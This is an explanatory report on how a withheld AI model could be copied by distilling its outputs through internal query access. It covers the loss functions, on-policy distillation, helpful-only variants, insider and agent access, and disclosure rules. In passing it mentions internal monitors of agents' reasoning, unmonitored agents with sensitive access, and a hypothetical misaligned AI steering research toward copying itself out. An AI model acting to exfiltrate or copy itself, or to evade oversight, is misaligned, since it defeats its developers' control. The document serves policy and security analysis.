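# Copying a withheld AI model through internal query access

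## What is distillation, and why can it threaten a model that is never released?

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The procedure works just as well without the consent of the teacher's owner, because it needs only the text the teacher produces, and anyone who can put questions to the model can collect that text.

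Companies withhold some of their strongest models from general release and use them only in-house, perhaps with a few chosen partners. The public can't query a withheld model, and its developer can closely guard the file that contains it. But staff, contractors and automated tools still query the model every working day, and each answer is a possible training example. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an employee distilling a withheld model. Most of the evidence comes from distillation campaigns against public models, so applying it to withheld models is extrapolation.

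### How a student learns from text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text about four characters long in English. It uses stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. To write an answer, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

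Suppose someone wants to make a weak student better at school mathematics. They put a few thousand problems to a strong teacher and keep the written solutions. One problem concerns a tank that holds 240 litres and drains at 15 litres a minute: how long until a full tank is only a quarter full? The teacher writes that a quarter of 240 is 60, so 180 litres must drain, and 180 divided by 15 is 12 minutes. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make that solution more probable as the student's own continuation of the problem. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

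L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, y₁, y₂, … are the teacher's tokens in order, and p_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to each token given the problem and the teacher's earlier tokens. The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the student assigns it a probability near 1, and adds more as that probability falls.

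An untrained student might tend to divide 60 by 15, and so give the number 180 in the solution, treated as one token, a probability of only 0.05. The loss on that token, using natural logarithms, is 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.5. A routine word to which the student already gave 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 throughout. Nearly all of the training signal therefore comes from the places where the teacher's solution differs from what the student would have written, which in a worked solution are often the steps that matter.

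The formula rewards the student for matching the teacher token by token, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher makes a mistake, the student lowers its loss by making the same mistake, and the formula gives no reward for a different, correct solution. The teacher's weights do not appear in the formula, so someone without access to them can still use it to train a student.

The formula also shows how much of the teacher's behaviour the student is trained to copy. If q is the teacher's probability distribution over whole answers, the loss averaged over many sampled answers to a problem comes to H(q) + KL(q ‖ p_θ). H(q) measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and training the student cannot change it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, and it reaches zero only when the two agree. So with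 enough samples and a student large enough to fit them, minimising the loss moves the student towards the teacher's behaviour on the problems in the collection. The loss does not directly train the student on any other problems. A student trained on problems about tanks may generalise to problems about swimming pools, but the loss does not guarantee it.

A company can distil its own model more easily than an adversary can. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, explains in its *Issue Brief* (2026) on the subject that authorised distillation can use the teacher's internal probabilities or the activity inside its network, whereas an adversary often has only the outputs. The probabilities are much more informative. At the position of "180", they show the company how likely the teacher was to write each alternative, while an adversary working from the text sees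 only that the teacher wrote "180" this time and has to recover the rest from repeated samples. The Forum says the student's capability depends partly on the number of outputs and the computing power available for training.

A student model learns more from written-out working than from answers alone. In the tank problem, it can learn the method from the steps but hardly anything from "12 minutes". Many current models write out their working before the final answer. Developers usually hide this reasoning trace from customers or show them only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) calls the hidden working "protected reasoning" and warns that extracting it can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

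### The weights, a near-copy, or one skill

Someone who wants a withheld model's capabilities could try to obtain any of three things, which differ considerably in the resources they require and what they yield.

A thief who takes a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including any that nobody thought to test. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), the developer then loses all control of the model, and the thief can train away its safety measures, use it to automate AI research, or misuse it on a large scale. The thief needs hardware to run the model but does not have to train anything.

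A near-copy is a student that nearly matches the teacher on the tasks that matter, although its weights differ. Its maker must gather outputs across all of those tasks, start from a model that is already fairly good, and pay for the training. The near-copy can still fall short in ways that are hard to predict, and it tends to lack the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) objects to illicit distillation mainly because it lets a developer copy advanced capabilities without building safeguards to match.

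The most modest aim is to copy a single skill. The Frontier Model Forum lists mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and tool use, working with images and diagrams, and general problem-solving as common targets. It notes that the choice depends on the purpose, so someone planning cyberattacks might concentrate on advanced coding. A student that learned only to find flaws in software might do everything its maker wanted, even if it were a poor copy of its teacher by most measures.

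A company may withhold a model because of one skill, so anyone who copies just that skill has taken what the company meant to withhold. But the skill may be hard to copy on its own. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a withheld model with exceptional hacking ability, attributes that ability to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, a student model may need much of the same general strength before it can use the hacking skill.

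### Why companies withhold models

The model in that announcement was Claude Mythos Preview, the best-documented case of a company withholding a model because of what it could do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), signs during training pointed to unusually strong abilities, and the company for the first time held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed that it could, on its own, find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers didn't know about.

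On 7 April, six weeks after its staff had started using the model, Anthropic announced it and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. According to the system card, the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks. Anthropic could still decide to release the model later.

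On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement, said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse of the model's hacking skills, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model of the same class with safeguards that block hacking and sensitive biology. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received a companion model, Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

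The two lines have continued in parallel since then, except when the US government used export controls to suspend access to both. On its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November 2026 version, Anthropic states that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos. A model can therefore be partly withheld. Anyone with an account can collect Fable 5.2's answers on history or accounting, and would gain little by bribing an employee for them. Inside access would be more useful for copying the behaviour that the safeguards suppress, which is still withheld from the public.

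Anthropic's "Model 2" is withheld more completely. The company disclosed its existence in a risk report in August 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the report as saying there were no current plans to release it externally. Anthropic used it heavily inside the company. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that researchers used it to write software, generate training data for AI models and automate other engineering work. Anthropic rated it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

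Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains and never intends to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) considers other possible reasons for withholding it. The model might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors. He points out that its lead is uneven in the company's figures. On Anthropic's general index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he estimates is about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. These figures don't establish why Anthropic kept the model back, but they suggest that a rival would want it for help with building AI.

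Delaney and colleagues expect that consideration to become more important. They argue that as models speed up AI research, companies may become reluctant to release the ones that help most, for fear of helping competitors. The gap between internal and public models would then widen, making the internal ones more attractive to steal. Even without such a policy, nearly every leading model is withheld for some time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch in 2023. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before release, and the internal period may have been longer. A copy made from inside the company gives a head start that lasts until the model's release, or indefinitely for a model like Model 2.

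### Reaching the outputs without a public interface

Copying a public model begins with an account, and outside campaigns have relied on fraudulent accounts and resellers. A joint US advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), treats these campaigns as a national security matter but accepts that distillation itself is a legitimate research technique. Fraudulent accounts and resellers don't work against Model 2, because it has no sign-up page and no reseller has access to sell.

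The remaining route is internal query access, which is permission to send requests to the model inside the company and read its answers, without access to its weights. Anyone who wants the outputs must have this access, or recruit or impersonate someone who does. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, and an intruder is an outsider who uses stolen or wrongly granted access. People without permission have already used Mythos Preview. When a company shares a withheld model with partners, the partners' staff can query it too, so there are more people to recruit or impersonate.

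Delaney and colleagues treat insiders as one of two main threats from internal models, the other being misbehaviour by the models themselves. They largely set aside outsiders acting alone, because they think stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one. That seems right for weights, but an outsider can buy a public model's outputs and can't buy a withheld model's. Withholding a model therefore makes distillation harder for outsiders, but it does much less to stop someone whose job is to query the model. Copying through outputs is also not among the three kinds of harm they build their framework around: sabotage of AI research, direct misuse of a model's abilities, and theft of the weights.

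Distillation is also hard to tell from ordinary work inside a company. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on synthetic data that other models had generated, and its researchers use Model 2 to produce training data. Saving many answers from a strong model to train another may be part of an engineer's job, so whether it is an offence depends on where the answers go afterwards.

How much this should worry a developer depends first on how much output a useful copy would take and how close to the original it could come. It also depends on the breadth of access, since a handful of researchers poses a different problem from thousands of staff, partners and automated agents. Finally, it depends on whether logging, quotas and altered outputs can limit copying without preventing people from doing the work the company built the model for.

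## Who can query a withheld model, and how does automated research widen that access?

Outsiders know little about how many people can query a withheld model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) therefore describes forms that internal access could take, without claiming that companies use any particular one. In the widest form, every team can use the model, including people who had no part in building it, and so can AI systems built into the company's daily work. Contractors may have access too, depending on their contracts and confidentiality agreements.

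A company can instead restrict the model to selected teams or projects, chosen for their expertise, security clearance or seniority. Stix and colleagues include government partners and outside testers in this group, along with the engineers who built the model or its safeguards. The narrowest arrangement limits access to a few people, such as senior managers and the board, or in the extreme case the chief executive alone.

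Internal access can differ between models at the same company. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, but according to thezvi, Anthropic did not expect to deploy Model 1 widely, even inside the company. The August 2026 risk report that disclosed Model 2 also mentioned Model 1, which is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

Under either of two published definitions of internal deployment, the people who can query a withheld model may include many whom the developer does not employ. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, a definition Mythos Preview stopped meeting when partners received it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for tasks that shape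 its own research or infrastructure, even if outsiders can use it too.

### Contractors, partners and software

Contractors may be a very large group. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Anthropic's August report, puts the number of outside contractors affected by a single faulty setting at about 50,000. These contractors were giving feedback on models. The figure doesn't show how many of them could reach a withheld model, but it does show that a company's model users can include many people who aren't employees.

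By June 2026, Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to about 200 partner organisations. Anthropic chooses the organisations, but each partner's managers probably choose which employees use the model. Anthropic may then know which organisation sent a request but not which person, and it has to rely on the partner to vet that person.

The remaining users are programs, including agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. To query a model, a program presents a credential, usually a secret key that identifies its account to the server. A company might issue such a key to a tool that reviews every change to its code, and the tool would then query the model all day without anyone typing a question. Whoever controls the tool can query the model through it, even if they are not an approved user.

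These programs can also have wide access to other company systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 check a draft section of the August report. The company gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and the codebase, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The check took 24 minutes. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 95% of the company's own active users use plugins in a given week. These are add-ons that can link an agent to company data and tools. Among OpenAI's business customers, the share is 21% at the most advanced firms and 9% at typical ones.

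More people can read a model's outputs than can query it. The code an agent writes goes into a repository that other engineers can open, and the training data a model generates goes into storage that other teams use. A list of people permitted to query the model therefore understates how many could collect its outputs.

### How automation multiplies the users

Research automation starts to widen access when a model becomes useful to people who had no reason to use it before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of work inside the company, reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents in January and used them daily by mid-August. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Attendance fell at the office hours some teams held for colleagues with faulty experiments, and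 one team stopped holding theirs. As staff come to rely on agents for such help, taking the model away disrupts their work more.

Each person then runs several agents at once. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours of agent work per eight-hour human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, users at the company's 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which requires running at least three agents at once for part of the day.

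Agents can also start other agents, called subagents, and give them parts of a task. Suppose that 50 researchers each start four agents, and that each agent starts five subagents to read papers, write code and check results. The company's list of approved users still has 50 names, but 200 agents and 1,000 subagents are now sending requests on their behalf. If each researcher starts eight agents instead, the number of programs doubles to 2,400 with no change to the list.

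When agents start subagents, it can become hard to tell which person is behind a request. The company can add up everything a researcher has obtained if every subagent's requests carry the name of the researcher who began the chain, but not if they carry only the name of a shared service. Some agents run on a timer or start when another program finishes a job, so there may be no person who asked for that specific work. Even when requests carry a researcher's name, the researcher may never have read them.

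OpenAI's figures suggest that a company can trace much of this activity if it tries to. OpenAI counts how many agents each researcher runs at once, including subagents started by those agents, so it can link subagents to a person. But it notes that its figures on coding agents cover most use but not all, because the tools change so quickly. Among the incidents in Anthropic's August report, thezvi lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. It seems that companies can identify the person behind most requests, but that gaps open as staff adopt new tools.

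People still direct much of the work. Over the six months before OpenAI's September account, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Stix and colleagues describe a possible progression from a model that helps with individual queries, to one that takes over part of a person's work, to a "virtual worker" that handles whole projects or replaces teams. They allow for the possibility that AI systems become the only users of an internal model. A list of human users could then be almost empty while the model answered more requests than ever. In a footnote on threats they don't examine, they also include a misaligned AI system that steers research towards copying itself out of the company or towards external distillation.

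### How much insiders use

OpenAI has published the best public figures on how much AI is used internally. It values that use at list prices, which are what outside customers would pay. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median at $2,400 a day, about four times the August figure. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

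These sums combine withheld and released models, and a switch to more expensive models would raise them even if the amount of text stayed the same. Customers also pay for the text a model reads, but only the text it writes is directly useful for training a student, so working out how much training data such a sum would buy takes a separate calculation. The figures do show that very heavy use is normal. Someone who used ten times as much as the median researcher in August would have been near the 90th percentile, alongside many colleagues with legitimate reasons.

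Anthropic has described its internal use in more general terms. In February 2026, it called Claude Opus 4.6 its most capable model and the one it used most internally, mainly for coding, data generation and other agentic work. Six months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the same uses for Mythos 5 and Model 2, according to Axios. Anthropic therefore seems to put its stronger models to the same heavy internal use, whether or not it plans to release them. By August, according to 吕, Claude had written the great majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase.

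Stix and colleagues give only older indications for Google and Meta. Google generated more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024, and Meta kept the TestGen-LLM tool for internal use on Instagram and Facebook. Neither fact shows how many people could query a model the company was withholding.

### Whether researchers expect the best models to stay inside

The number of people inside a company matters more if it keeps its best research models to itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep models capable of accelerating AI research internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. Field and colleagues also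 report in their abstract that 17 of the 25 expected systems with advanced coding or research skills to be "increasingly reserved" for use inside companies or governments. This is a looser claim, since someone who expected a few public releases could still accept it.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. In 10 interviews, researchers pointed to limited computing power, because a company that serves a model to customers can't use the same machines for its own research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

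In six interviews, participants mentioned the fear that capabilities would spread. One participant, a PhD student, predicted that a company would withhold a large model partly "because it risks distillation" and would sell customers cheaper models that it had distilled from the large one.

Those who expected public release mostly gave financial reasons. A startup founder argued that holding a model back is expensive for companies that must keep raising huge sums and showing investors growing revenue. Researchers in seven interviews thought governments might step in to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves.

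The study is a useful record of how people in the field reason, but weak evidence for how likely each outcome is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed to take part. Ten of those came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Only seven worked at a leading AI company at the time, though another four had previously. The researchers used Claude to sort the transcripts into categories. Events since then have partly supported each side, as Anthropic released a model of the Mythos class with safeguards but withheld Model 2.

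### What developers have to disclose

In their April 2026 guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, Delaney and colleagues describe three sets of rules that touch on internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have largely the same text. They require developers of frontier models to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also review whether their safeguards are adequate when they decide to use a model extensively in-house, and must report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards, so a developer mainly has to follow the plan it wrote.

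The European rules are less explicit. The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, but does not state whether internal use counts. The accompanying Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, defines "use" to include use by the developer. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and must describe their security measures. They must also protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves.

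A company could comply with all of this and reveal very little about who can query its models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments. It is also unclear whether these duties cover copying a model through its outputs. A company might reasonably conclude that a copied model poses no catastrophic risk, or that an insider who saves the model's answers hasn't stolen the model.

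Delaney and colleagues propose a much fuller report, in which the developer makes a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that its internal use is acceptably safe. The argument should cover means, motive and opportunity for both insiders and misbehaving models. For insiders, the developer would show how much more someone could do with the internal model than with public ones, how it vets staff and handles those who cause concern, and what stops or detects misuse. If a new model or an incident undermines the argument, the developer would have 14 days to update it. Otherwise it would report every quarter.

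In the part on opportunity, Delaney and colleagues ask roughly how many employees and contractors are allowed to query a model, how many are allowed to train it further, and how many have access to its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. They also ask how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters. The developer would explain whether it logs every interaction, whether it looks for unusual patterns, and how it limits use. The report on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex because a malicious insider could exploit such details.

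For distillation, the number of people who can query the model is the most important of these counts and likely the largest. But a headcount would miss much of the effect of automation, because a company could report the same 50 researchers two quarters in a row while the number of programs working for them doubled. The proposed evidence on means also fits distillation poorly because it focuses on whether the model helps insiders make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Someone making a copy needs a suitable student model and enough computing power outside the company, and neither depends on such help.

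Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosures that would fill part of the gap. Companies would report the approximate number and seniority of staff with access, the share of internal computing for running models that goes to internally deployed ones, and how long agents typically work unsteered, from seconds to days. A regulator that also knew the total volume of outputs could estimate how much text the model produces per person with access. Companies have some grounds to object, since a sudden shift in computing could reveal a new project to competitors. Charnock and colleagues would therefore limit public reports to summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted auditors.

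### Narrow access and what it costs

The basic case for narrow access is arithmetic. Suppose that each person who can query a model has a one in 10,000 chance of misusing that access in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least one of n people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If each user poses a one in 10,000 risk, a figure invented for illustration, the total risk is about 0.2% with 20 users and about 26% with 3,000. For any small risk per user, the total grows almost in proportion to the number of users until it becomes large.

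But the calculation overstates the benefit of narrow access. It assumes an outside recruiter is equally likely to target anyone, but a determined one would target the few people who still had access. It also leaves out how much output each person can collect. Cutting the number of users from 3,000 to 20 reduces the number of people who might misuse the model, but doesn't limit the amount each of the 20 can collect. If each runs dozens of agents, one account may produce as much text as a whole department once did.

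Narrow access can also weaken oversight, so a company that hides a model from nearly everyone to reduce the risk of copying might fail to notice other dangers. Stix and colleagues warn that when only selected teams can use a model, fewer people know what it can do and what those teams are using it for. They expect little or no meaningful oversight when only a few leaders have access, assuming strong confidentiality agreements. People from outside the company can also help it notice dangers. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

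It is harder to measure how much restricting access would slow research. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average gain in productivity among staff who used Mythos Preview, so taking the model away from most of them would greatly reduce their productivity. But gains on individual tasks don't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments still need computing power and people still have to decide what to pursue. According to 吕, Anthropic judged in August that AI had significantly accelerated its research and development but had not yet doubled its overall speed.

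OpenAI provides the closest thing to an experiment. On 7 August 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing that researchers devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures cover reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. They imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

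Researchers quickly found other uses for the machines when a strong model became harder to work with. That is encouraging for anyone who wants tighter limits, but it doesn't show that the limits did little to hold back research. OpenAI measured how busy the machines were, not how much researchers learned, and an experiment on a weaker model may be a poor substitute. The company also restricted where people could run the model, which is different from reducing the number of people who could query it.

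Who can query a withheld model depends largely on why the company is withholding it. If the reason is one dangerous skill, such as hacking, most staff lose little from narrow access because they can do their jobs with another model. But if the company is withholding the model because it speeds up AI research, the company gains most by giving it to as many researchers and agents as it can.

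## What can people inside obtain that outside customers cannot?

Customers of a public model receive its answers, usually with a summary of its reasoning. Staff with internal query access receive at least that much from a withheld model, which customers can't use at all. Staff can also have the withheld model grade another model's work, and some can open shared stores of code and data that the withheld model produced.

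Unlike outside customers, some people at AI developers can read the model's full reasoning, see the probability it assigns to each token, query versions that rarely refuse, or train related models that share its starting weights. Developers haven't said how many staff can do these things, so we can only guess whether an ordinary employee can.

### Full reasoning

Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has shown customers summaries of its models' reasoning by default, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is that interprets the company's report. A summary leaves out most of the steps a student model could learn from, including the false starts and the checks that caught them.

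Companies show unsummarised reasoning to selected people. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access to their most capable internal models with "raw chains of thought". At Anthropic, automated monitors check the reasoning of many internal agents, and researchers review about 50 flagged sessions a week by hand. Engineers elsewhere in a company might well see full traces too, since these help them work out why an agent failed, but no published account confirms this.

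### What token probabilities add

Someone who has the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token can train the student to match all of them, instead of only making the chosen token more likely. The loss at one position is

L = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum is over the possible tokens v, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for v and q(v) is the student's. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from earlier, computed at a single position rather than over whole answers.

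Suppose the solution to the tank problem has reached "a quarter of 240 is 60, so", and only three tokens can follow. The tokens "180" and "three" lead to "180 litres must drain" and "three quarters must drain", which are both correct. The token "60" leads to the mistake of draining only 60 litres. With the invented probabilities below, the loss is 0.877 + 0.056 − 0.124 ≈ 0.81.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from all the probabilities | Push from one sample of "180" |
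|---|---|---|---|---|
| "180" | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| "three" | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| "60" | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.55 | −0.60 |

The last two columns show how hard a training step pushes each token's score up or down. The score is the number that the model converts into a probability. The push is p − q when training uses all the probabilities. When it uses a single sample, the calculation is the same except that the sampled token is given probability 1 and the others 0.

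Training on the single sample lowers the student's probability of "three", even though it is a good continuation according to the teacher's probabilities. One time in 20, the sample will be "60", and training will push the student further towards the mistake. The full probabilities show at once that "three" is a reasonable alternative and "60" is not.

These errors cancel out over many samples. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a research post from an AI company, notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities and leads to the same objective. The advantage of having the probabilities is therefore that the student needs fewer samples. Estimating the 5% figure with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 475 samples at that one position. The real saving is smaller, because a student also learns from similar positions in other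 problems.

Staff who distil a company's own models may routinely work with these probabilities. An employee who uses a chat window or coding agent needs only text, and there is no public evidence that such tools return anything more.

### Having the teacher score the student's attempts

A student trained on a teacher's solutions learns only about situations the teacher gets into. If it makes an early mistake the teacher never makes, its training hasn't prepared it for what follows, and its errors build up.

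On-policy distillation avoids this problem by training the student on text that it wrote itself. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the attempt. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. The average penalty at a position is the reverse KL divergence:

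KL(q ‖ p) = E_{v∼q}[ log q(v) − log p(v) ]

The symbol E_{v∼q} means the average over tokens that the student writes. In the example, a student that writes "60" incurs a penalty of log(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. If it then writes "divided by 15 is 4", the "4" incurs almost no penalty, because the teacher would also write 4 after those words. The penalty therefore falls on the step where the attempt went wrong. Thinking Machines found the same pattern in a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a student had treated as pure arithmetic. The phrases that led to the mistake received heavy penalties, and the wrong final answer received none.

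Thinking Machines compared on-policy distillation with ordinary distillation on a small open model, Qwen3-8B-Base. After training on a larger model's solutions to 400,000 problems, the student scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Thinking Machines extrapolated that reaching 70% this way would take about two million problems. On-policy distillation raised the score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 problems and used 9 to 30 times less computing, depending on whether generating the teacher's solutions is counted. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, public reports on the Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 models describe on-policy distillation or close relatives of it.

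The method mostly strengthens what a student can already do. If the student almost never writes the right token, the teacher's feedback cannot reinforce it, so developers usually train on the teacher's own text first. Reverse KL also tends to make a student's answers less varied. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* counters this by adding forward KL, the loss in the previous section, wherever the teacher's probability is spread across many tokens. In tests on three small students, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points.

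The simplest version needs one probability from the teacher for each token the student wrote. LMSYS (2026) describes training software that can also keep several candidate tokens at each position. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B Models 40x Faster with TRL* explains that forward KL then compares the models on the teacher's most likely tokens, while reverse KL compares them on the student's most likely tokens.

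An insider would find this hard to arrange in secret. A chat window doesn't return probabilities for text that someone else supplies, and the student must exchange attempts and scores with the teacher throughout training. That requires a steady connection into the company's systems if the student runs outside, and other staff may notice if it runs on the company's machines. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that many of its people could notice and investigate unwanted use of its AI chips.

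Any employee who can send the model text can get cruder feedback than per-token scores by asking it to grade the student model's attempts. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes people asking a model to explain its grading criteria in full, or to criticise and improve another model's reasoning. Thinking Machines points out that a single score provides a fixed amount of information however long the attempt is, while per-token scores provide more for longer attempts. A written critique probably falls between the two.

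### Versions that rarely refuse

Anthropic trains a "helpful-only" variant of each production model to refuse less often. It needs these variants because an ordinary model would refuse requests in some safety tests, such as those involving dangerous biology. Anthropic also uses them to generate training data for misuse filters and to simulate users with dangerous knowledge in safety tests. Withheld models have such variants too. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a virology trial.

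A student model trained on refusals learns to refuse and learns little about the subject of the request. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that when Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, so a customer who collects those answers is copying the weaker model. But Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no such switch. Access to a helpful-only teacher, one trained to answer without refusing, is therefore a large advantage for someone who wants hacking skills but only a small one for someone who wants help with ordinary software.

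These variants also have flaws that a student could copy. Anthropic tested one and found that it made up facts slightly more than the standard model did. It also still refused requests on rare occasions, including some about handling model weights.

Anthropic hasn't said publicly which staff can query helpful-only models. It says it doesn't generally use these models for ordinary advice or in Claude Code, its coding tool, so most employees would have no routine need for access.

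Far more people have had access to models with some of the filters off. These filters are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, so the model is still trained to refuse when they're off. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons didn't run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, because of the faulty setting that affected about 50,000 contractors. The lapse covered around 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so a large group with little vetting had a kind of access that customers didn't.

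### Related models and subliminal learning

Someone inside may also be able to train an earlier or related model that shares the teacher's starting weights. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that sharing starting weights can change what a student learns. They told a teacher to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, then trained a student on the remaining numbers without the instruction. When asked, the student named the teacher's favourite animal as its own far more often than it had before training, an effect they called subliminal learning.

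The preference generally passed on only when teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning the same weights before the final stages of training. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the number lists then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to a small change in each weight. A student at the same starting point takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap between that movement and the teacher's own is

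Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. Since Δ includes the love of cats, the student may acquire some of it. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

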